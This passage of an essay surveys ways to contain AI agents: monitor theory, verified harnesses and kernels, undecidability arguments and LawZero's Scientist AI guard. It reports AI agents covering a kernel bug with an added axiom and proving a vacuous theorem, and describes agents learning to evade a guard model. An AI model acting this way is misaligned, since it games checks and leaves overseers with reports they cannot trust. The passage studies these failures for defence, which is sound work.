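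Such a law would take years to have its full effect, because existing chips would stay in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which supports governing AI through hardware, accepts that much of the world's computing power would be outside any such system during the transition. Countries without the law could also keep using ordinary chips.

Mickens and colleagues concede that their arguments about AI with human-level reasoning are speculative, but they want researchers to start work before the danger is obvious, and they compare starting early to heeding the first warnings about climate change. Until a law applied to every company, one that adopted Guillotine voluntarily would label its model as possibly dangerous on every connection, while its competitors' models would connect without that label.

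## Proving that the boundary holds, and the limits of such proofs

Mickens and colleagues want developers to prove that Guillotine's software is correct. Such a proof is a mathematical argument, which a computer can check step by step, that a program obeys a stated rule in every possible run. Anderson's tiger teams could not show this by attacking a system. But some rules can't be enforced by any layer that works by watching what a system does, so no proof could show that such a layer enforces them.

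### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a layer can enforce if it only watches a program run and stops it before a forbidden step. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way.

A monitor sees what the program has done so far. It cannot see what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different data. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation shows at a definite step of a single run. Let $p(\sigma)$ mean that the run $\sigma$ obeys the rule. Let $\sigma_{\le i}$ be the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$, and let $\tau\sigma$ be a finite run $\tau$ that continues with $\sigma$. An enforceable rule must satisfy

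$$\neg p(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i\; \neg p(\sigma_{\le i}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg p(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg p(\tau\sigma) \text{ for every } \sigma.$$

Computer scientists call a rule a safety property if every violation of it appears after finitely many steps and nothing the program does later can undo the violation.

In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. In the first, the program has read no file and may do anything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, in which the program may do anything except send. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it.

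This rule is crude because it blocks honest messages along with leaks. People usually want a rule that no message reveals anything about the file, but that rule is not a safety property. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on whether the program would have sent a different message if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one of those runs. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks but also blocks some harmless runs. CaMeL's tags make the same compromise in a finer-grained way.

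A monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce a duty to act. Once a seller has taken a payment, the monitor can block everything except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing. A deadline would make the violation occur at a definite step, but the monitor cannot keep the deadline from passing. To make something happen in time, a layer must be able to act itself, as Auto GCAS does when it pulls up the aircraft.

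Even an enforceable rule needs a monitor that is tamper-proof and always in force, as Anderson required. Schneider warned that the file example works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, some of which may be deep in the system.

### A proof that covers every action the AI could choose

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that PocketFlow, an open-source agent harness of about 100 lines, enforces rules of this kind whatever the model outputs.

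The proof treats the model as a source of typed actions, meaning that each action must be one of four fixed kinds. The harness turns each action into a boundary event, which is an effect on the outside world or, if the harness refuses the action, no effect. Under the policy, the agent may read files only under a chosen folder, may call only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a set number of steps.

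The harness is a state machine. In state $s$, which includes the number of steps taken so far, it receives action $a$, produces event $e$ and moves to state $s'$. The policy is a formula $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$ that is true when the step is permitted. For a request to read file $f$, a simplified harness would follow the rule

$$e = \begin{cases} \text{read}(f) & \text{if } f \text{ is in the folder and steps remain} \\ \text{no effect} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

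The proof that the agent reads only files in the folder has two cases. If the condition holds, $f$ is in the folder, and if it fails, the agent reads nothing. Neither case depends on why the model chose $f$.

A real harness has more detail, so Moon and Varshney use two state machines. An abstract one, $M$, expresses the boundary rules, and a detailed one, $I$, describes how the harness operates. The theorem has two premises:

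1. Whatever sequence of actions $M$ receives, every step obeys its policy $\Pi_M$.
2. $I$ refines $M$. The two start in matching states. Whenever $I$ takes a step, $M$ can take a step on the same action that produces a matching event and leads to a matching state. If the step in $M$ obeys $\Pi_M$, the step in $I$ obeys the corresponding policy $\Pi_I$.

It follows that for every sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \ldots$ of the permitted types,

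$$\Pi_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) \quad \text{for every step } i.$$

The machines start in matching states, and by the second premise, each step in $I$ has a matching step in $M$. Matching the steps one at a time builds a complete run of $M$ with the same actions. By the first premise, every step of that run obeys $\Pi_M$, so every step of $I$ obeys $\Pi_I$.

This result represents the model only as a sequence of actions and holds for every sequence, including the one a hostile superintelligence would choose, so the guarantee does not depend on the model's aims or training. Yudkowsky argues that an AI can think of more plans as it becomes more capable. The list of action types stays fixed, but a more capable AI could still find more harmful ways to combine permitted actions.

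Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny checked both premises and the final result for PocketFlow, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each route through the program. It then translated the verified program into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

### Where the guarantee stops

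The result protects the outside world only if the agent has no way to affect it except through the harness. This is Anderson's requirement that the monitor is always in force, and Dafny does not check it. The corrected count for *Governed MCP* showed that developers can easily get this wrong. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend a sandbox underneath, to limit the damage from any path that bypasses the harness.

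The guarantee also depends on how narrow the actions are. If one of them is "run a shell command", the proof shows only that the harness allowed a shell command. For tool calls, the PocketFlow policy checks only which tool the agent uses, so limiting an email tool's recipients would require more rules.

Another gap lies between the proof and the running program. The theorem is about the detailed state machine, which leaves out timing, hardware and programs that run at the same time. For instance, the checked rule about files requires that the text of a path begin with the name of the permitted folder, but the file's actual location depends on how the operating system interprets the path.

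The method cannot verify truthfulness, because no formula over actions and events can express it. The assistant that sends Dana a slanted summary would still pass, because it uses an approved tool.

A proof can also succeed without proving anything useful. Language models wrote most of the specifications and proofs, and Moon and Varshney tested whether the models should see the harness's code while writing the rules. One test program could read documents only from an approved list. The template for the rules had a record of tool calls but no record of documents. A model that had seen the code left the tool-call record empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no tool calls were recorded, so the proof showed nothing about the documents. Dafny still accepted the proof, and the specification passed three automatic quality checks. A model that had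 not seen the code entered the documents as tool calls, so the rule applied to them.

### seL4, a kernel with a proof

A verified harness still runs on an operating system, and a flaw in that system could let an agent bypass the harness. The main precedent for a verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel, which means it provides only the most basic functions and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Alhindi used seL4 to restrict agents' permissions.

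In 2009, seL4's developers completed a proof that the kernel's code always follows a precise description of what it should do. The description covers every possible situation, so the proof also rules out crashes and unsafe operations. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 lines of C code and was itself 200,000 lines long. Designing, building and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. These figures give an idea of how small a monitor had to be for people to verify it completely, as Anderson had wanted.

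In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later work that extended the proof to the machine code the processor runs. This work also proved that the kernel enforces access permissions and controls the flow of information between programs. Schneider showed that no monitor can enforce the information-flow rule exactly by watching a single run. A proof can establish that the kernel follows this rule because a proof can compare all the runs the kernel allows.

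The proof rests on assumptions, and Trustworthy Systems describes these as the places where faults can still occur. One assumption is that about 600 lines of assembly code, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct. Another is that the hardware works as described. Guillotine uses separate cores because hardware can reveal more information than its description suggests.

### AI agents that write the proofs

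Few developers can spend 25 person-years on a kernel. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort of writing proofs by hand, and AI has quickly reduced that effort.

The best attempt on seL4 before Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 and proved only 27 percent of 340 selected theorems. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, they trained a model small enough to run locally, which proved 52 percent of 660 theorems. The comparison is rough because the two sets of theorems differ. In both cases, people had already stated the theorems and built the surrounding proof, which is a large part of the work.

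Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6*, had AI agents help build an entire proof for the xv6 kernel, a small system from MIT for teaching students how Unix works. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and was not designed for verification. The two researchers finished in 102 days, spending less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of some rented computers. Even if both had worked every day, that would be little more than half a person-year.

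The proof covers the kernel's machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Work on the proof uncovered eleven bugs in xv6, including some that could crash the kernel, and one in the standard description of the processor. One of the xv6 bugs could let a processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program after the kernel had loaded a new one. xv6 normally runs on an emulator that did not behave this way, so tests there would have been unlikely to reveal the bug.

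Keeping a proof up to date also takes less work than it used to. Every change to the kernel shifts addresses throughout the machine code and breaks many of the proofs. The researchers moved 26 times to a new version of xv6, and the typical update took an agent 35 minutes.

These figures do not show that the same effort would reproduce seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove that xv6 prevents one program from leaking data to another, or that it ever produces any output. They also did much of the design themselves. The agents were good at completing proofs but poor at finding the right concepts to organize them, such as treating the contents of a disk as files and directories. Without such concepts, they sometimes added material for days without getting closer to a proof.

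The proof checker Rocq verifies the finished development, so nobody has to read all 1.6 million lines, which would be too many to read carefully. But Rocq cannot check whether the theorem is the right one to prove, so people still have to read its statement and everything the statement refers to. This is about 4,600 lines of the researchers' own definitions and about 21,000 lines that describe the processor.

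Two incidents show why this reading matters. In the first, an agent that could not complete a proof changed the kernel's code and added a new axiom, an assumption that the checker accepts without proof. The axiom covered up a real bug that the agent had not noticed. People can catch this because the checker can list a theorem's axioms. In the second, an agent proved that files survive a power failure, but the theorem assumed that each restart began with a fresh disk, so it was true but worthless. The agents' notes recorded the problem among many minor details, and the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether every task was complete. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues more generally that AI has changed the effort needed to produce proofs but not, by itself, the effort needed to trust them.

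The mathematical model of the machine needs checking too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor design, and compared the results with their model. They found 35 discrepancies. Most did not affect xv6, but some led to substantial changes. For example, the disk handled requests in order in the model but not in the emulator.

The part of the theorem most relevant to AI safety concerns unverified programs. A user can run any program in a sandbox, and the kernel still keeps its own data intact. The program also cannot change any files except those that were already open to it. But until the machine restarts, the theorem does not cover what appears on the screen, so the program might deceive the user with a false prompt that looks like the system's own.

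Proofs have become easier to produce, which is useful now that AI can find flaws in ordinary kernels faster than people repair them. A company could probably have a verified layer beneath its agents within months if it kept the layer small and employed people who could judge whether the theorem is the right one to prove.

### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) may seem to conflict with the idea that developers can prove a boundary holds. Its argument starts from the harming problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program will harm humans.

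In symbols, suppose that a procedure $\text{Harm}(R,D)$ could always answer this question for program $R$ and input $D$. Let HaltHarm be a program that runs any program $T$ on input $I$ in isolation and then does something harmful. Then

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T,I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ finishes on input } I.$$

The procedure would therefore also solve the halting problem.

To extend the argument from programs to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI can simulate any program and that the state of the world, which it takes as input, may contain any such program. Their strict definition of containment requires a control strategy to stop the AI when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. A box that blocks everything keeps everyone safe but does not count as containment. The theorem rules out a perfect judge of harm, which is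 much less than the paper's title suggests.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that engineers only need to reason about particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and that they regularly do so. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

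CSER added that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. This argument is less convincing now that agents routinely write and run new programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had also argued that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for hard problems such as epidemics and climate change.

A better reply, suggested by the xv6 proof, is that a layer can check each attempt as it happens. Undecidability prevents it from knowing in advance which programs will attempt something forbidden, but the layer does not need that knowledge to do this. The xv6 sandbox accepts arbitrary programs, and the theorem about the kernel still holds because it covers the kernel's response to whatever they try.

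### The theorem about rulebooks

Some layers must judge a program before it runs, for example when an agent writes code that will run on machines the layer does not control. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines this case. In its setup, a gatekeeper reads a program and decides whether it may run. One rulebook covers what is allowed and another covers what is forbidden. Every verdict needs a certificate, meaning evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

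The theorem assumes that programs can perform any computation, with unlimited time and memory, and that the rules concern only visible behaviour. It covers three rules: a program must never perform a forbidden operation (Pérez-Acle calls this "opening the safe"), must not publish output that depends on a secret, and must eventually answer every request. The table shows whether some procedure could eventually confirm every true case without ever confirming a false one.

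| Rule | Every violation | Every compliant program |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Never let output depend on the secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, within a time limit | Yes | Yes |

The proof for the first rule uses the same construction that Alfonseca and colleagues used. It involves a program that tries to solve a puzzle and opens the safe if it succeeds. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the program until the safe opens. But if it could certify every safe program of this kind, it could also correctly identify every computation that never finishes, which no procedure can do.

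One such program looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. To certify it, somebody would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote. The program passed all its tests, which ran for up to a million steps, but they don't rule out that it opens the safe later.

Every sound rulebook, meaning one that never clears an unsafe program, also fails to clear some safe program of about the rulebook's own size. One such program searches for a certificate that the rulebook would accept as proof that the program is safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook cleared this program, the program would open the safe, and the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore never clears it, so the search goes on forever, the safe stays closed, and the program is safe but uncertified.

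When programs have a time limit, the gatekeeper can judge each one by running it for the full period, but no faster method works for every program. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so any verdict that comes while the program still has time to act on it will be wrong. A gatekeeper that is always right must take about as long on some programs as it would take to run them in a sandbox.

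Such programs hardly ever arise by chance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program of the shortest length but missed 30 percent of those of the longest length. A 128-step test caught all the unsafe programs. An AI that wanted to pass such a test could delay the forbidden step, so these rates don't show how well a short test would work against it.

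### What refusing costs

A common reply to both theorems is that a layer can refuse whatever it cannot prove safe. The theorems would then limit how useful the AI can be before they limit how safe it is. Pérez-Acle makes part of this reply exact. Let $P$ be the set of permitted programs, $O$ the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to allow, and $A$ the ones it does allow. The gatekeeper does its job if

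$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

It only has to find a checkable set $A$ that lies between the other two, not recognize every permitted program. Linux does something like this with small programs that extend its kernel. A verifier admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

For rules like "never open the safe", the reply is right, and the loss of some safe programs can matter less than it sounds. A layer that can monitor the program as it runs doesn't have to refuse any safe program, because it can wait and block the forbidden operation itself. If a layer must decide before the program runs, the safe programs that the proof shows it must reject are mostly of little use, such as the one that only searches for its own certificate.

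The loss of usefulness can still be large in practice, because real checkers are much cruder than the best possible one. Pérez-Acle tested the simplest safe list, which admits a program only if it contains no forbidden operation. The list admitted 72 percent of safe programs with three internal states, but only 47 percent of those with five. Programs this small can be checked exactly, so the loss came from the crude list and not from undecidability. Operators who find that a strict layer limits usefulness too much may relax it, which makes the system less safe.

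Proof-carrying code could reduce the effort that verification takes. Whoever writes a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the rule, and the layer only has to check the proof. An AI that can write such proofs could choose a program that does its task and that it can prove safe. The AI would not need to be trustworthy, provided that people had chosen the statement to be proved. If the AI could choose the statement, it might prove something as empty as the theorem about the fresh disk.

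The reply fails when doing nothing breaks the rule. A program that never does anything visible obeys the first two of Pérez-Acle's rules but violates the third, because it never answers a request. Refusing to act would break any rule of this kind, so the layer needs a safe action of its own, as Auto GCAS has.

The reply also assumes that people can define what the layer must prevent. Pérez-Acle treats the forbidden operation as a specified event, not as a model of harm, and Moon and Varshney's policy likewise consists of events that a program can recognize. Nobody has a formula that identifies slanted summaries, so a layer that refused every message it could not prove harmless would have to refuse every summary the assistant wrote for Dana.

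## Using one AI to guard another: the Scientist AI proposal

A person who compared the assistant's slanted summary with the supplier's email would probably notice the slant, though nobody can write a formula that detects it. Some researchers therefore want the enforcement layer to include a guard model, an AI that judges whether to allow another AI's proposed action. AgentKernel, Governed MCP and some coding agents already use ordinary language models in this role.

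Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, doubt that anyone can formally state the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. They compare the problem to writing laws without loopholes. But they also distrust today's language models. These models learn first by imitating people, who sometimes deceive, and then by earning people's approval, which can reward flattery.

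Scientist AI is a proposal for a different kind of guard, one that would predict events without trying to influence them. Its proponents believe an AI agent is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, goals and ways to act. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to report a probability. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it.

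### The decision rule

In the 2025 proposal, the guard first considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, since a rule such as "do not mislead customers" can mean several things. It then estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them. If the probability is above a threshold, the system blocks the action.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the risk of going ahead with the risk of holding back. Let $H$ be a harmful event that the designers have specified, $c$ the context, and $Q$ the guard's probability estimate. The system blocks action $a$ if

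$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, a) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{no action}) \ge \alpha, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The left side measures how much the action raises the odds of harm, on a logarithmic scale, and $\alpha$ is the threshold.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55 percent chance that they would and a 30 percent chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so it withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 percent, giving the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, which adds 3.7 on the logarithmic scale. An email that raised the chance from 1 percent to 1.1 percent would add only 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore block the answer and allow the email.

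This scale makes the rule strict about rare disasters. An action that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.3, so the same threshold would block it. The rule is more lenient when harm is already likely, since going from 50 to 60 percent adds only 0.4.

The rule assumes that inaction is the cautious choice, so it needs a different baseline when inaction is dangerous. Small increases in risk can also add up. If 1,000 actions each added 0.01 to the chance of harm and the effects accumulated fully, that chance would rise from 1 percent to more than 99 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore also set a limit for the whole deployment, but leave open how to divide it among individual actions.

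### Caution when theories disagree

A guard may have several theories about what an action will do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose relying on a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. Each theory $\tau$ has a weight $P(\tau \mid D)$, its probability given the data $D$. This weight is higher if the theory fits the data well and was plausible to begin with. For an action in context $x$, the guard uses the theory

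$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H \mid x, \tau, D).$$

Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 0.0006 |
| B | 30% | 1% | 0.003 |
| C | 10% | 40% | 0.04 |

The weighted average is about 4.4 percent, so a guard that compared it with a 5 percent threshold would allow the action. The cautious rule instead selects C and blocks the action. If C had a weight of only 0.1 percent, the rule would select B and allow the action, so a far-fetched theory cannot block every action.

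With enough data, the selected theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. Because the selected theory has the largest product, it could predict less harm than the true theory only if it had a larger weight, and the true theory eventually has the largest weight. This proof assumes that the true theory is among those considered and that the observations are independent samples from one source. It does not establish how much data is enough. The paper also has a bound for data that are not independent, as when an agent's actions affect what it sees next, but it holds only with a certain probability.

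### How the system would learn

The 2026 design separates facts from claims before training starts. Suppose the supplier's email says that the supplier has a new bank account. The training data would record as a fact that the email contains this claim. Whether the account exists would be a separate statement. The system would have to estimate its probability, because a real account could explain the email, but so could fraud. Scientist AI would learn what probably caused someone to write such text, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue it.

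LawZero expects this to make the system harder to manipulate. If someone writes an email telling the guard to ignore its instructions, the guard would treat this as a fact about what that person wrote, not as an order.

The system can estimate a probability directly or by reasoning through intermediate statements, and training penalizes it if the statements' probabilities are inconsistent. If $z$ is an intermediate statement that may be true or false, the two routes should satisfy

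$$Q(H \mid x) = \sum_{z} Q(z \mid x)\,Q(H \mid x, z).$$

Suppose the guard estimates that a summary has a 20 percent chance of being misleading, with a 50 percent chance of causing harm if it is misleading and no chance otherwise. Together, these estimates imply a 10 percent chance of harm. If the guard estimated 1 percent when asked directly, a system that blocks anything above 5 percent would block or allow the summary depending on which estimate it used. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models violate simpler rules of probability, and tests whether current frontier models satisfy this rule without special training.

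In the long term, Bengio and colleagues plan to train the Scientist AI from scratch. In the short term, they would fine-tune an existing language model to explain and estimate risks. This guard would be available sooner, but it would start from a model that had learned to imitate people, which training from scratch is meant to avoid.

### Why the guard might not side with the agent

A guard with its own goals might let a harmful action through because the result served those goals. The main argument that Scientist AI would not do this is that its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. It learns from a fixed set of data, and developers do not choose between versions based on what happened after deployment. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for accurately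 predicting events it could influence would have a similar incentive.

The system would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to carry out a long-running plan. Its training would favour short theories, which counts against theories with hidden goals. Adding ten bits of hidden instructions to a theory makes it 1,024 times less probable before the data are considered.

Training could still produce a dangerous guard by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this. They group possible predictors by their loss, a score for how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ the most that training can multiply that share. Then

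$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise that share at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million. The theorem is simple, but the argument depends on $C$ and $R$ being small, and neither can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that $R$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

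The case for a small $R$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a guard for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure depends almost entirely on treating the errors as independent. A single misconception, such as mistaking flattery for support, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 had that misconception, $R$ could be about one in 100.

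Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that the guard is unlikely to have harmful goals. An agent could still deceive an honest guard, and the safety case does not cover questions designed to mislead the guard. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the guard to be at least as capable as the agent, with extra time to reason about difficult cases. The 2024 paper also notes that an agent might seek out situations where harm occurs but is not recorded as harm.

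### The project in late 2026

Scientist AI is still mainly a theory. The 2026 safety case specifies what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve, but it does not provide a finished algorithm and leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

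In late November 2026, LawZero's research page featured the original proposal, a non-technical overview and an experiment on whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity, none of which tests a guard. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components.

The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guard that attaches to other companies' models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. If those products follow the short-term plan, the safety theorem will not cover them, because it assumes the new kind of training.

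### Ten harmful actions in a million

Even an accurate guard produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, of which ten are harmful. The guard catches 99 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. The expected results are:

| | Flagged | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful actions | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 999,990 harmless actions | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |

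On average, one harmful action would get through for every ten million actions. About 99 percent of the flagged actions would be harmless. If a person spent five minutes on each, reviewing them all would take about 84 hours. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more harmful actions through.

Existing systems can do much worse. At the error rates from Governed MCP's 101-request test, a guard checking the million actions would miss about two harms and raise about 140,000 false alarms. The same system did much better on its other test, so a guard's error rates depend heavily on the actions it judges.

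The agent chooses those actions, so the guard may catch fewer than 99 percent of them. Suppose developers test the guard on 100 kinds of harmful action, all equally common. It always catches 99 kinds and always misses the last. Its measured success rate is 99 percent, but if the agent uses only the last kind, all ten harmful actions get through.

This can happen even if the agent does not know about the guard. If training rewards successful actions but not blocked ones, it favours actions that the guard misjudges. An agent defeated a learned filter this way in a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues.

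This is a problem if developers use Scientist AI, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, to evaluate an agent during training and recommend changes. That could remove dangerous behaviour, but it could also teach the agent what the guard misses. Developers could reserve a second, different guard for testing. If the second guard flagged many actions that the first allowed, the agent might have learned to exploit the first guard's mistakes.

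### A simple layer or a capable one

A spending limit is easy to verify, but it cannot distinguish honest purchases from fraudulent ones. A guard model might, but it is far too complex to verify as Anderson required. Relying on the guard makes it part of the trusted computing base. Bengio and colleagues try to justify that trust with an argument about how the guard was trained rather than a proof about the finished network.

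*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a limit, much like Pérez-Acle's, on guards for language models that can produce any text. If no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The result gives no estimate of how often a guard would make mistakes in practice, so an imperfect guard may still be very useful.

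*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a more practical objection to Scientist AI. If the guard is less capable than the agent, it cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. If the guard is trustworthy and as capable as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent, especially since the guard would probably cost about as much to run.

One reply is that a guard is useful even if a safer alternative exists, because companies are already building agents and will probably continue. Bengio and colleagues give this as their reason for designing a guard. They also suggest that stronger guarantees may require building the agent itself from Scientist AI and adding guards to it. This suggestion largely accepts the objection, since the trusted system would replace the untrusted one.

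Another reply is to use several guards. If two guards each missed 1 percent of harmful actions independently, both would miss only one in 10,000. But two copies of the same model would probably make the same mistakes, so together they would still miss close to 1 percent. Guards with different designs and training data would help more, though they might still share misconceptions common in human writing.

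The most promising reply is to combine a simple layer with a capable one. A small, verified layer would set firm limits, such as whom an assistant may email and how much it may spend. The guard model would review the actions those limits allow. It could refuse an action but never grant extra permissions. A faulty guard could therefore block useful work, but the limits would hold even if the agent deceived the guard completely.

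The simple layer could also reduce false alarms. Suppose fixed rules identified 95 percent of the million actions, such as reading files in a sandbox, as safe to allow without review. The guard would then judge only 50,000 actions and raise about 50 false alarms instead of 1,000. It would still catch 9.9 of the ten harmful actions, provided the rules exempted none of them.

Even together, the two layers would not stop slanted summaries in the email task if the agent had learned to write ones that the guard rated as fair.
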